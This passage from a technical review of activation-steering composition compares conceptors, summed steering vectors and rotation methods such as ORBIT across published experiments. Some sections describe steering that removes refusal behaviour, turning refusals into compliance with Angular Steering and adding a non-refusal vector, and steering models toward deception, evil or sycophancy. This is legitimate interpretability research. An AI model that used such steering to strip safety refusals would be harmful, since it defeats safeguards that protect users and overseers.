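Few behavioural constraints need to be this strict. An insurer that wants German replies would ask for a certain component along the German vector and leave the rest of h alone, rather than confine h to a "German subspace", because h also has to represent deductibles and policy numbers. The components along k vectors can always be set to chosen values if the vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others. This uses up k dimensions, as a prohibition would, and the Gram matrix correction is one way to do it. If one vector is the negative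 of another, h cannot have a component of 1 along both.

A prohibition can also block a push. If b lies inside the forbidden span, no permitted activation has any component along b. This rarely happens by chance, since fifty random directions in a 4,000-dimensional stream contain on average 50/4,000, or 1.25 percent, of the squared length of an unrelated vector. It is more likely when the constraints are related, as when an insurer forbids a set of "salesmanship" directions that together contain most of what makes a reply friendly.

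### Limits of the analogy

Applying orthomodular lattices to steering is an inference from the mathematics. The lattice papers above are about quantum theory or pure algebra, and the steering studies below do not use orthomodular lattices. Moreira and colleagues represent concepts as subspaces in learned embeddings, but they do not edit a running model. The inference is sound for ablations because they are projections, so the theorems apply to them directly, but the theorems fit other interventions less well.

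Addition is not a lattice operation. Adding a vector twice moves h twice as far, whereas ablating a direction twice has the same effect as ablating it once. Addition also moves the zero vector, which belongs to every subspace. The activations with a component of exactly 1 along v form a flat sheet that misses the origin, so the sheet is not a subspace and the lattice does not include it.

The lattice also doesn't capture the size of an angle. Two lines at 89 degrees fail to commute, as do two lines at 45 degrees, although the norm of the commutator is 0.017 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second. Vectors estimated from a few hundred texts are almost never exactly perpendicular, so by this standard hardly any real constraints commute. Intersections are just as sensitive to small changes. Two identical planes share two dimensions, but if one tilts by a hundredth of a degree in a 4,000-dimensional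 stream, they will usually share none.

Many constraints are thresholds. A reply is cautious enough if its caution passes some level, and more caution may do no harm. The activations with v·h ≥ τ form a half-space, everything on one side of a boundary, rather than a subspace. Xiong (2026) uses half-spaces to define concepts in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*. Each attribute, such as "can fly" or "lays eggs", has a direction and a threshold, and a concept is the region where all of its attributes pass their thresholds. "And" is still intersection, but of half-spaces instead of subspaces. If the attribute directions are linearly independent, some activation satisfies every threshold, and one can shift the origin so that all the boundaries pass through it.

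After that shift, two half-spaces with perpendicular directions share a quarter of all possible directions for h. If the cosine between them is −0.45, as it was for the concise and expert vectors, they share about 18 percent. The shared region disappears only when the two directions are exactly opposite. Ten half-spaces with mutually perpendicular directions share only 1 direction in 1,024, but an edit can still move h into that region, whereas two small unrelated subspaces share no directions.

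Half-spaces also change the logic. If "or" means the union of two regions and "not" means everything outside a region, the distributive law holds, as it does for any sets. Xiong, by contrast, defines "or" as the most specific concept that covers both original concepts, so "sparrow or robin" becomes something like "songbird".

Xiong tested the idea on WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy, with attribute labels written by GPT-4o. For three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, a direction and a threshold recovered the labels with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 70 to 83 percent across five domains. A simpler method based on averages scored 50 to 68 percent. The results for "and" are less convincing. Nothing is both a horse and a zebra, but the top ten terms for "horse and zebra" were all words for horses, such as "pony" and "stallion". Xiong scored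 words that the models had already embedded, and did not steer the models' output.

Finally, an activation can lie in the required subspace without producing the required behaviour. Suppose overconfident texts average 7 along v and cautious texts average 3. Ablating v sets the component to 0, which is typical of neither group, and later layers may respond in ways you couldn't predict from either set of texts. A behaviour may also depend on more directions than the researcher has found, as with general refusals, which Wang and colleagues could not control reliably with five. The lattice can guarantee that an activation satisfies a list of geometric conditions, but testing is needed to find out whether the reply satisfies the insurer.

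### Conceptors: a softer "and" and "not"

The closest experimental test of this kind of logic uses conceptors, which Herbert Jaeger introduced for controlling recurrent neural networks. A conceptor scales each direction by a factor between 0 and 1, whereas a projection keeps some directions and deletes the rest. This scaling avoids the fragility of exact intersections.

To make a conceptor, a researcher records N activations for a concept, stacks them as the rows of a matrix X, and computes the correlation matrix R = XᵀX/N. The conceptor is

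C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹.

Here α is a setting called the aperture, not a steering strength. This C gives the best trade-off between reproducing the recorded activations and keeping its own entries small. Along an axis where the activations have average squared size σ, it multiplies by

σ / (σ + α⁻²).

With α = 10, α⁻² is 0.01, so C keeps 99 percent of the component along an axis with σ = 1, half along one with σ = 0.01, and about 1 percent along one with σ = 0.0001. As α grows, C approaches an ordinary projection onto the span of the recorded activations.

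The logical operations need only the conceptors, not the original data:

NOT A = I − C_A

A AND B = (C_A⁻¹ + C_B⁻¹ − I)⁻¹

OR follows from these by De Morgan's law and is equivalent to adding the two correlation matrices. AND gives the same result in either order, even if the two conceptors do not commute. The inverses exist only if no scaling factor is zero, so the formula needs a limiting version when there are fewer texts than dimensions.

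If the two conceptors have the same axes and scale one axis by a and b respectively, their AND scales that axis by ab/(a + b − ab). The table compares this with applying one conceptor after the other, which scales that axis by ab.

| Factor for A | Factor for B | A AND B | A, then B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

Soft factors break some basic rules. "A and A" should equal A, but it reduces a factor of 0.9 to 0.82. "A and not A" should be empty, but it reduces a factor of 0.5 only to 0.33. The operations become the intersection and complement of subspaces only when all the factors approach 0 or 1. Conceptors are therefore related to the subspace lattice but not identical to it, so testing them does not directly test the lattice's theorems.

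### The first composition test

Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, first tried this on GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, two open models that are now several generations old. They steered with h′ = βCh, where β rescales the result. The tasks had one-word answers, such as the opposite of a word or the capital of a country. On single tasks in GPT-J, conceptors scored 52 percent on opposites and 82 percent on capitals, compared with 21 and 32 percent for adding the average activation. Subtracting the model's general average activation from the added vector raised addition's score on capitals to 64 percent.

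To test composition, they built three tasks that each combined two functions, such as translating into French and giving the opposite. They compared the AND of two separately made conceptors with the average of two separately made vectors. AND scored higher on all three tasks, but on two of them it scored lower than a single vector made directly from examples of the combined task. The averaged vectors were uncorrected, and uncorrected vectors had done worse on single tasks, which may have enlarged AND's advantage.

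### Conceptors on current questions of meaning

In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) moved from one-word tasks to sentiment, political leaning and depressive language. They analysed the geometry of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B, and ran the steering experiments on the two Gemma models. They built each conceptor from 100 pairs of contrasting sentences, pooling both sides, so a sentiment conceptor covers both positive and negative sentences.

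Pooling both sides matters when imposing a constraint, because a conceptor multiplies h by a positive factor along each of its own axes. It can shrink or stretch a component, but if h points away from caution along one of these axes, it cannot reverse that component, whereas adding a vector could. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues found that on the Gemma models the sentiment subspace contains at least 95 percent of the difference-in-means vector, but this does not show, as they argue, that conceptors can achieve any effect that additive steering can.

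Their own results fit this objection. When the prompt told the model "You are a republican", the political conceptor raised the share of left-leaning choices from 50.3 to 54.0 percent and of right-leaning choices from 44.0 to 46.0 percent, making the model more political without pushing it toward one side. In a sentiment test, they measured how often steering raised the intended sentiment above the unsteered level. On negative prompts, an ordinary difference-in-means vector pointing toward negative sentiment succeeded 72 percent of the time and the conceptor 48 percent. On positive prompts, the opposite vector succeeded 64 percent of the time and the conceptor 76 percent. Each vector did badly on the other kind of prompt, which is a drawback for strengthening sentiment in general but not for producing one particular tone.

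Their main comparison used two additive baselines designed for pooled concepts. "Addition" adds the average activation over all the concept's sentences, and "DiffMean" first subtracts the average over neutral sentences. On 500 new prompts, conceptors scored highest for all three concepts in both models. In the smaller model, their lead was clear for sentiment (68 percent against 56 percent), but their lead for politics (53 percent against 50 percent) was within the sampling error for 500 prompts.

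The most often cited advantage is stability. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues call a combination of settings degenerate if its replies average more than twice the length of unsteered ones, which usually means the text is repetitive or incoherent.

| Method | Degenerate settings |
|---|---|
| Conceptor, interpolated | 13% |
| DiffMean | 30% |
| Conceptor, replacing h | 38% |
| Addition | 58% |

The figures of 13 and 58 percent compare the gentlest conceptor method with the harshest additive one. Interpolation uses h′ = (1 − β)h + βCh with β no higher than 0.8, so it always keeps at least a fifth of the original activation. Full replacement, h′ = βCh, was degenerate more often than DiffMean, although it typically steered better than interpolation. These percentages count settings rather than replies, and they depend on which strengths the researchers tried. All of them come from steering one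 concept at a time, so they provide little evidence about the stability of stacked constraints.

### When AND and AND-NOT carried information

To see when composition should work, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues measured the overlap between concepts as the average of cos²θ over ten principal angles. Sentiment and political leaning overlapped by about 0.19, and two narrower topics, abortion and LGBTQ rights, by about 0.50. They expected AND to be nearly empty for the first pair and informative for the second. In an appendix, the overlaps for the same pairs at layer 15 of the smaller Gemma model are 0.28 and 0.53.

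Like Moreira and colleagues' summed score, this average cannot distinguish shared directions from oblique ones. With an overlap of 0.50, the two subspaces could have five directions in common or none.

Some of the overlap may have little to do with the concepts. Postmus and Abreu explain that a model's activations tend to be offset from zero in the same direction, whatever the text. The conceptors here use uncentred activations, so this common direction probably appears in every concept's subspace. One fully shared direction out of ten would add 0.1 to the overlap, about half of the 0.19 for sentiment and politics.

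The large-aperture conceptors also contain far more than ten directions. At α = 10, the scaling factors in the smaller Gemma model add up to between 196 and 198, out of a maximum of 200 set by the number of training sentences. Such a conceptor is almost an ordinary projection onto everything in those sentences, including their grammar and subject matter. The model's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, so two unrelated subspaces of this size would share only the zero vector. Whatever AND keeps at that setting therefore reflects something the two sets of sentences share, which may not be the concepts themselves.

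For the behavioural test, they wrote 300 multiple-choice questions for each pair of concepts and ran them on the smaller Gemma model. Each question had one answer that matched both concepts, one that matched only the first, one that matched only the second, and one that was neutral. They measured the probability of each answer after a single pass through the model, using the best settings for each method. AND-NOT means keeping the first concept and suppressing the second.

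| Answer | Unsteered | AND | AND-NOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both politics and sentiment | 0.26 | 0.32 | – |
| Sentiment only | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Both abortion and LGBTQ rights | 0.29 | 0.34 | – |
| Abortion only | 0.20 | – | 0.27 |
| LGBTQ rights only | 0.31 | – | 0.22 |

AND raised the probability of the "both" answer by 0.06 for the pair with little overlap and by 0.05 for the pair with more. These similar increases don't support the claim that AND needs overlap. The results for politics and sentiment are better evidence for that claim. There, AND did not make the model choose the "both" answer more often, and it raised the politics-only answer from 0.28 to 0.31. That looks more like a general shift toward politics than a true combination.

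AND-NOT worked better. It moved probability from LGBTQ rights, the suppressed topic, to abortion, the wanted one, and the share of questions on which the model chose the abortion-only answer rose from 19 to 30 percent. The abortion conceptor alone had raised that answer's probability only to 0.25. This fits the expectation that removing part of a subspace is easier than finding an intersection, though the evidence comes from one pair of topics.

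The politics and sentiment result is harder to explain by geometry. The sentiment conceptor alone raised the sentiment-only answer to 0.28, and AND-NOT raised it to 0.33. The politics-only answer stayed near its unsteered level, and the neutral answer fell from 0.20 to 0.12. If the two subspaces were perpendicular, "sentiment and not politics" would be the same as "sentiment". AND-NOT may have removed a direction common to both sets of sentences, or the difference may come from choosing the best settings separately for each method. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues did not test summed or subtracted steering vectors on these questions, so simple vector arithmetic might have done as well.

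## The case for adding separately made vectors

The simplest way to impose several constraints is to make a steering vector for each one and add them all. This should work if behaviours and concepts lie along approximately orthogonal directions in activation space, a common hypothesis stated in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025). Adding a vector for German would then barely change the activation's component along the vector for caution. On this basis, *First-Order Steering* (2026) simply sums the vectors. An insurer could keep a library of vectors, one per requirement, and switch any of them on or off. None of this needs further training, and Kang and colleagues argue that methods which learn how to combine vectors lose what made steering attractive.

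Separately made vectors could plausibly be added with little interference because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. In a 4,000-dimensional stream, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4000, or 0.016, so at equal strengths each vector would change the shift along the other's direction by about 1.6 percent. With twenty random vectors active, the other nineteen would typically change each shift by about 7 percent, because overlaps of random sign partly cancel. But behavioural vectors are not random, and the cosine of −0.45 between concise and expert is far outside this range. Addition is therefore likely to work only if the vectors an operator wants to combine have cosines closer to those of random vectors than to −0.45.

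### One merged vector or five separate ones

Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) reported early evidence against addition in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat toward and away from five behaviours, including agreeableness, wealth seeking and myopia (preferring a small reward now to a larger one later). The model answered two-choice questions and was scored on the share of its answers that matched the behaviour. They made each vector from 500 questions by subtracting the activations for the non-matching answer from those for the matching one.

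When each vector was applied alone at layer 15, four of the five moved the answers in both directions. The fifth, for sycophancy on political questions, had almost no effect. All five were then merged into one vector and tested in eight variants: as a sum or a mean, with or without each vector's own tuned strength, and added or subtracted. Only myopia showed a substantial effect in the intended direction. Wealth seeking hardly changed under any variant. Anti-immigration answers generally became rarer when the merged vector was added and more common when it was subtracted, the reverse of what was intended. Some variants made the model give the same answer to nearly every question.

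Injecting the five vectors separately, one at each layer from 11 to 15, looked more promising than merging them. Myopia and wealth seeking changed about as much as they had when steered alone. Agreeableness and anti-immigration changed only slightly and less reliably, and agreeableness shifted in the wrong direction at small strengths. At a strength of 1 in either direction, the model's accuracy at predicting ordinary text and code fell by only a couple of percentage points. Van der Weij and colleagues had expected edits at neighbouring layers to interfere with one another, but concluded that this was less of a problem than merging. They suggest that separate injection disturbs each behaviour's activation pattern less.

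However, their comparison changed the strengths as well as the layers. Averaging five vectors reduces each to a fifth of its strength, so the mean would have weak effects even if the vectors were perpendicular. Only the weighted sum kept every vector at the strength that had worked alone. Adding it raised myopia by more than the myopia vector alone did, but subtracting it also raised myopia, which does look like interference. The separate vectors also had more chances to succeed, because they were tried at 81 shared strengths between −2 and 2, while each merged variant was tried at only one.

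The layers may matter less than this experiment suggests. Edits persist in the residual stream, so by layer 15 the stream contains roughly the sum of all five vectors, plus whatever the intervening layers computed from the first four. Every later layer therefore receives something close to a merged vector.

### Two instructions in one reply

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, worked with narrower constraints that a program can check. They made vectors by subtracting the activations for a request from those for the same request with an instruction added. Twenty requests were enough to make a vector for including a particular word. To exclude a word, they subtracted its inclusion vector, because vectors made from instructions to avoid a word often made the word more likely.

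Changing a vector's strength can also control how much it affects the output. Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, answered a request for a film plot in 324 words without steering. Adding the conciseness vector at strengths of 10, 20 and 40 shortened the reply to 203, 81 and 23 words, respectively.

They then steered Phi-3 with two vectors at once, pairing format instructions with conciseness, and lowercase text with an excluded word. They added each vector at the layer where it had worked best alone, such as layer 12 for length and layer 28 for word exclusion. The model followed both instructions better in both pairs, though they expect conflicting instructions to need more careful balancing. They used separate layers because merging vectors had failed earlier, and did not try the same pairs at a single layer.

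This was not purely constant-strength addition either. For format instructions, Stolfo and colleagues calculate the strength at each token position as

c = z̄ − u·h,

where u is the unit vector for the instruction and z̄ is the average component along u in examples that contain the instruction. The edit therefore brings the component along u to its usual level for that instruction. If an earlier edit has already pushed h toward u, this one shrinks to compensate. Some of the success with format and length may come from this adjustment, since the format edit usually came after the length edit.

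### Three attributes in four models

Kang and colleagues give the fullest defence of plain addition. They suspected that earlier failures came from poorly chosen layers and strengths. They tested Llama-3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 at 14 and 32 billion. The three attributes were output language, conciseness, and one related to refusing requests.

They first steered each attribute alone, generating replies to 70 prompts for each combination of layer and strength. Language steering worked best at the earliest of four candidate layers and failed almost completely at the last, whatever the strength. The other two attributes generally worked best at the second layer. They then combined the vectors at the layers and strengths chosen in these tests. For comparison, they gave the unsteered models written instructions for the same attributes, using the best of three wordings for each.

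| Combination | Average score against prompting | Variation across languages |
|---|---|---|
| Language and refusal-related | Higher in all four models | Widest in the 8B Llama |
| Language and conciseness | Generally lower | Wider than for the pair above |
| All three | Higher in all four models | Wider than for either pair |

The 70B Llama had the largest and most consistent lead when language was combined with the refusal-related attribute. When language was combined with conciseness, the 14B Qwen did best and the 8B Llama did worst. Each score is a harmonic mean that includes the relevance of the reply.

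But prompting is a weaker baseline for some combinations than for others. Safety training teaches models to keep refusing some requests even when a user tells them not to, and Kang and colleagues mention that the prompted replies in the three-way test were often refusals. Both combinations on which the added vectors beat prompting include not refusing as an attribute. The remaining combination asks for a short reply in a given language, as an insurer that wants short answers in German would. Models readily attempt this when asked, and prompting generally did better there.

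The vectors could also interfere with each other and still beat a prompt. The overall scores are a poor test of interference because they cover more measures as attributes are added. Suppose language and relevance both score 0.9 under language steering. If adding conciseness steering leaves both unchanged and conciseness scores 0.6, the harmonic mean falls from 0.90 to 0.77 without any interference. It is therefore encouraging that, in the 32B Qwen, adding the refusal-related vector lowered the score relative to language steering alone in only two languages, German and Russian.

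Two details of the scoring make the rows hard to compare. Replies could run to 512 tokens when conciseness was one of the attributes, but only 64 otherwise, so a reply that wasn't brief had much more room to switch out of the target language or become incoherent. In the three-way test, the conciseness score compared the length of every model's replies with the length of the 8B Llama's, so a naturally brief model got a higher score.

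### Whether separate layers make the difference

Kang and colleagues attribute their success partly to injecting each vector at its own best layer. But conciseness and the refusal-related attribute share a layer in all four models, so the three-way combination adds two vectors at one layer, and it still beat prompting. Language and conciseness, the pair that did worst, always had separate layers. "Best" is also a loose description, since they tried only four layers per model and then used the same relative positions in every model.

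Poor placement can still ruin an edit. For example, language steering fails at the last layer. Adding vectors at every layer is not a safe default either. Gurgurov and colleagues do this with a constant strength and report an average of 49.6 for pairs of a language and a behaviour, compared with 72.4 for prompting. The narrower question is whether two vectors that both work at the same layer would work better if one were applied at a different layer.

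Wicaksana, Qorib and colleagues (2026), in *SYNC*, compared a single merged vector with separate vectors at fixed layers. They tested seven undesirable traits, split into a group of four and a group of three, and made the vectors in two ways. They measured control by the slope of the rated behaviour against steering strength, with a steeper slope meaning better control. The separate vectors gave the steeper slope in 11 of 14 comparisons on Llama-3.1-8B, but in only 6 of 14 on Mistral-7B.

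However, the merged vector was an average, so it applied each trait at a quarter or a third of the strength used in the separate-layer version. If effects were proportional to strength, correcting for this would leave separate layers ahead in only 6 of 14 comparisons on Llama and 1 of 14 on Mistral. This correction is crude, because the ratings stop at 5 and stronger edits can make the text incoherent. But it is large enough that the advantage on Llama may have come from strength rather than placement.

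Giving every vector its own layer also moves some of them away from the layer where they work best. On Mistral, three of the four traits in the larger group worked best at layer 0, so two had to move to layers 1 and 2. SYNC chooses each vector's layer again at every token, and it had the steepest slope of the three methods in 21 of 28 cases. But when Wicaksana and colleagues tested its parts, most of the gain came from adding the merged average at every layer while the model read the prompt, and less came from choosing layers token by token.

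Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) come closer to separating strength from placement in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*. They made vectors for 36 writing styles, such as a formal tone or rhetorical questions, and combined them in pairs on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Another language model rated how strongly the text showed each style and how coherent it was, both out of 100.

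| Method | Qwen: style | Qwen: coherence | Llama: style | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different layers, full strengths | 49.9 | 40.5 | 53.0 | 47.7 |
| One layer, orthogonalised, full strengths | 46.8 | 36.8 | 56.5 | 56.0 |
| One layer, mean at tuned strengths | 45.4 | 47.9 | 52.3 | 65.0 |
| Layer 20, mean of unit vectors | 56.4 | 75.9 | 49.2 | 87.6 |

The first two methods use the strengths tuned for each style alone. Their style ratings are within about 4 points of each other, and neither is more coherent on both models. The third halves those strengths and gains coherence while losing little style. The last scales each vector to about the average length of the vectors at that layer, whereas the tuned strengths ranged from roughly one to five times a vector's own length. It is by far the most coherent of the four, and on Qwen it also has the highest style rating.

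The total size of the edit therefore seems to matter more than whether it is spread over two layers. The comparison is imperfect because the second and third methods revert to different layers whenever two styles have different best layers. Subbiah and colleagues also considered only layers 16 and 20, and when two styles shared a best layer, they moved one style down one layer. Putting the two edits further apart might help more.

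None of the methods kept both styles at full strength. The average rating was 16 to 40 points lower than under single-style steering, and it fell further as the researchers combined up to four styles. For the method that takes the mean of unit vectors, part of this further decline comes from the averaging itself, because each vector has half as much weight in a set of four as in a pair. The researchers suggest raising the overall strength as more vectors are added, so turning on a constraint may require retuning the others.

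Vectors added at one layer can also work well for some pairs of traits and badly for others. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested all 171 pairs of 19 traits at layer 20 of Qwen3-8B. They used a single layer because the best layers for individual traits were close together. In 64 pairs, both traits stayed strong and near their single-trait levels. In 67, one trait dominated, and in the other 40, both fell by more than 20 points on a 100-point scale.

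No pair collapsed if it included one of the three traits that the model already showed without steering. The 40 pairs that collapsed were therefore all among the 120 in which steering had to produce both traits. Zeng and colleagues applied every vector at the maximum strength they tested, so lower strengths might prevent some of the collapses. The choice of layer cannot explain why some pairs collapsed and others didn't, because it was the same for every pair.

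### Near-orthogonality as the explanation

Kang and colleagues' second explanation is that their vectors combine well because they are nearly orthogonal. Across the four models, the cosine similarities between the language, conciseness and refusal-related vectors are close to zero at most layers. The main exception is that the language and conciseness vectors overlap slightly in late layers, and this pair also combines less reliably. In the 32B Qwen model, two language vectors worked less well when combined with the refusal-related vector, and they were the two with the highest late-layer cosine similarity to it.

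This is consistent with overlap causing interference, but it covers only three kinds of pair, all with small cosines. The pairs also differ in the length limits on their replies and in how well prompting handles them. The explanation also fits poorly with where the overlap occurs, because the cosines rise at late layers, while the edits are made at early and middle layers and may have changed direction by the late ones. Kang and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and the relationship imperfect, so it remains open whether orthogonality predicts success in general.

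## The case for geometric combination rules

If summed vectors fail because of their lengths and angles, a rule that accounts for both should do better, without any training. With plain addition, longer vectors outweigh shorter ones, opposed vectors cancel, and repeated additions can lengthen the activation far beyond its usual range.

Rescaling every vector to norm 1 corrects only their unequal lengths. Subbiah and colleagues found that after rescaling, one style tended to dominate the other more than it did with the separately tuned strengths. Other methods go further and change how the vectors are combined.

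### Rotating within one plane

Vu and Nguyen designed Angular Steering for a single behaviour. The method uses a plane that contains the steering vector and the direction along which that vector varies most from layer to layer. It rotates the part of h inside this plane to a chosen angle without changing its length. Vu and Nguyen point out that, at a fixed norm, additive steering and ablation are also rotations. Addition turns h partway toward or away from the steering vector, and ablation turns it to 90 degrees from that vector.

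Vu and Nguyen tested refusal on six models, trying angles in ten-degree steps around the circle. Replies went from refusal to compliance and back, although the effect was weak in Gemma-2-9B. Two 3B models often produced incoherent text when the method rotated every activation. Rotating only the activations that pointed toward refusal kept perplexity close to the unsteered level. Even then, Qwen2.5-3B lost accuracy on general benchmarks across about a third of the circle. Vu and Nguyen attribute this loss to other features sharing the plane.

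### ORBIT step by step

Ghasemi and colleagues extend this method to K attributes. ORBIT does the first two steps below once for each set of attributes, and the rest for every token:

1. For each attribute k, build a plane from vₖ, its steering vector scaled to norm 1, and a perpendicular unit vector qₖ, which captures the largest remaining variation among the pairs of example texts.
2. Combine all 2K directions into one set of perpendicular unit vectors, dropping any that are redundant. These are the columns of a matrix E.
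3. Compute each projection sₖ = vₖ·h and each gate gₖ = max(0, −sₖ).
4. Add up the gated vectors, r = Σ gₖvₖ, and scale r to norm 1 to get the target t. If every gate is zero, leave the token alone.
5. Split h into the part inside the joint subspace, h_in = EEᵀh, and the rest, h_out. The result is h′ = ‖h_in‖t + h_out.

The edit doesn't change the norm of h or the part of h outside the subspace. ORBIT makes this edit at the output of every normalisation step that precedes an attention or feed-forward step. This changes the input to those steps, so the residual stream changes only through what they add back.

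The concise and expert vectors have a cosine of −0.45. If a token's component in the subspace has norm 4, and its projections are −2 on concise and −1 on expert, the gates are 2 and 1. The combined vector r has norm √(4 + 1 − 1.8) = 1.79, so t has a cosine of 0.87 with concise and 0.06 with expert. Multiplying these cosines by the norm of 4 gives the new projections in the first row.

| Concise before | Expert before | Concise after | Expert after |
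|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1 | 3.47 | 0.22 |
| −2 | 0.5 | 4.00 | −1.80 |

In the second row, expert already has a positive projection, so its gate is closed and the target is the concise vector alone. The rotation then lowers the expert projection to −1.80. When a gate is closed, ORBIT doesn't push for that attribute, but steering toward other attributes can still reduce it. The expert gate may reopen at the next normalisation step, which would reduce concision somewhat.

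An optional last step, the boost, adds α Σ gₖdₖ, where dₖ is the attribute's difference in means projected onto its own plane. That difference already lies in the plane, so dₖ is the original steering vector at its original length. The boost is therefore gated additive steering, and it brings back the unequal vector lengths.

### Why separate rotations interfere

Suppose instead that we rotate h separately for each attribute, and that the concise and expert planes coincide. Turning h fully toward concise and then fully toward expert leaves it pointing along expert, with a negative projection on concise. In the opposite order, h ends up pointing along concise, with a negative projection on expert. The conflict is weaker if the planes overlap only partly.

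Calculating both rotations from the original h and adding the two changes makes the result independent of order, but it no longer preserves the norm. In this shared plane, an activation with projections of −2 and −1 has norm 2.9. Adding the changes raises the norm to 6.0, and averaging them lowers it to 1.5.

Ghasemi and colleagues compared ORBIT with such variants on Llama-3.2-3B. The unsteered model scored 6.75 for empathy and 1.94 for sycophancy. Adding the changes gave 6.88 and 1.88, averaging them gave 7.25 and 2.00, and ORBIT gave 8.75 and 3.44. ORBIT's advantage over averaging was smaller for concise and expert, where the vectors are clearly opposed and a joint method should help most. Averaging gave 6.13 and 7.69, and ORBIT gave 6.38 and 7.69. With about 16 replies per score, the 0.25 difference for concise is about four rating points summed over all replies. The variants only rotate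 activations, so the comparison isolates the effect of the joint subspace only if ORBIT ran without its boost.

### How well ORBIT combined tones and traits

The main tests covered all combinations of up to three attributes, taken either from five tones or from five personality traits (deception, evil, humour, empathy and sycophancy). With three models, that makes 18 settings. ORBIT had the highest average rating in 16 of them. In the other two, both with three tones at once, plain addition scored slightly higher. ORBIT's coherence was 2 to 7 points out of 100 below the unsteered model's, compared with 3 to 10 points for addition. Its geometric gain was positive in every setting, including those with three attributes:

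| Model | Tones: addition | Tones: ORBIT | Traits: addition | Traits: ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.13 | +0.02 | +0.11 | +0.99 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −0.02 | +0.59 | +0.06 | +0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.07 | +0.24 | +0.99 | +1.22 |

Ghasemi and colleagues conclude from the positive gains that all the targeted attributes improve together. Their other measures don't support this for three tones. On average, only 39 to 48 percent of the targeted tones improved in a given reply, and in Llama-3.2-3B the weakest tone fell by 0.99 points, as much as under plain addition. The results for traits are better, but their size is uncertain. For two traits in Llama-3.2-3B, the paper gives the share of targeted traits that improved as 57 percent in its text and 81 percent in its table.

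Much of ORBIT's effect may also come from the boost. The average rating on pairs of traits in Qwen-2.5-7B was 2.13 with addition at zero strength, which should match the unsteered model. Rotation alone raised it to 2.43, and the full boost raised it to 3.51. Doubling the boost raised the rating to 4.12 but cut coherence from 82 to 57.

A likely reason is that a rotation can only redirect the part of h that already lies in the subspace. In a 4,000-dimensional stream, a random activation has about 3 percent of its norm in any given four dimensions. The boost is still more than plain addition, which did not exceed 2.16 at any strength in the same sweep. But Ghasemi and colleagues did not test the gated boost without the rotation, so the gate may matter more than the geometry.

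Ghasemi and colleagues also applied addition at a single layer but ORBIT at every layer, and they think this difference is why ORBIT could shift traits such as deception. When Gurgurov and colleagues applied both methods at every layer, ORBIT scored slightly lower than addition on pairs of a language and a behaviour (48.2 against 49.6).

ORBIT also did better than MAT-STEER, which learns gates for a fixed set of attributes, and MSRS, which learns a subspace for each attribute. Both methods require training. All ratings run from 0 to 4. MAT-STEER raised the rating for three traits in Llama-3.1-8B only from 1.71 to 1.78, while ORBIT raised it to 3.46 but lost some coherence. A further test on 500 prompts used rotation without the boost and aimed for helpful, coherent and short replies.

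| Method | Helpfulness | Coherence | Verbosity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 3.47 | 3.68 | 2.71 |
| MSRS | 3.26 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| MAT-STEER | 3.23 | 3.46 | 2.89 |
| ORBIT | 3.47 | 3.76 | 2.50 |

ORBIT was the only method that made nothing worse, but its improvements were small. Both trained methods did worse than no steering, which makes them weak competitors here.

### What the gate and the fixed norm give up

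ORBIT's gate stops pushing a token towards caution once it is slightly on the cautious side, even if an insurer wants very cautious replies. The published algorithm includes a threshold τ in the gate, gₖ = max(0, −sₖ − τ). Ghasemi and colleagues set τ to zero in their main method, but setting it to −1 would keep the gate open until the projection reached 1.

Zero is also not always the right dividing line. If overconfident texts average 3 along the caution vector and cautious texts average 7, every projection is positive and the gate never opens. Vu and Nguyen found that harmful and harmless requests fall on opposite sides of zero for refusal, but this need not hold for other behaviours.

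*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) makes the permitted rotation proportional to |cos θ|, where θ is the angle between the activation and the steering vector. This is meant to avoid large changes to tokens that have little to do with the behaviour. Under this rule, a token that already expresses the behaviour strongly can get a large rotation, whereas ORBIT would not rotate it.

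When two target directions oppose each other, any single direction is a compromise between them, whichever gate is used. If two vectors have cosine c, no single direction can have a cosine above √((1+c)/2) with both. This limit is 0.52 for the "concise" and "expert" vectors, and it is 0.22 at c = −0.9. The Gram matrix correction compensates for this limit by making the edit larger, which a rotation cannot do.

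Steering two attributes at once is easier when one should go up and the other down. When used to make Llama-3.2-3B more casual and less expert, ORBIT raised the casual score from 1.50 to 8.19 and lowered the expert score from 7.31 to 1.41, while coherence fell from 95 to 84.

### Norm growth and interference in GEMS

In *GEMS*, Deng (2026) tried to separate two causes of failure by distinguishing growth in the norm from interference between directions. He made three vectors from prompts about a public-relations crisis, labelled them empathy, accountability and minimalism, and added all three at twelve consecutive layers of Qwen3.5-4B. At a strength of 0.5, the norm of the residual stream grew to 3.4 times its usual value, and the probability of the most likely next token fell from 43 to 11 percent.

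Deng measured interference by comparing the final layer's activation with each vector. The cosine was 0.64 to 0.66 when he injected a vector alone and 0.38 to 0.43 when he injected all three. He attributes the drop to overlap, since the vectors have pairwise cosines of 0.74 to 0.87. But vectors that similar should reinforce each other. If every pairwise cosine were 0.8, the sum of the three would have a cosine of 0.93 with each. Overlap could make the three effects hard to tell apart, but the drop looks more like a response of later layers to an oversized edit. The two causes may therefore be less independent than Deng argues.

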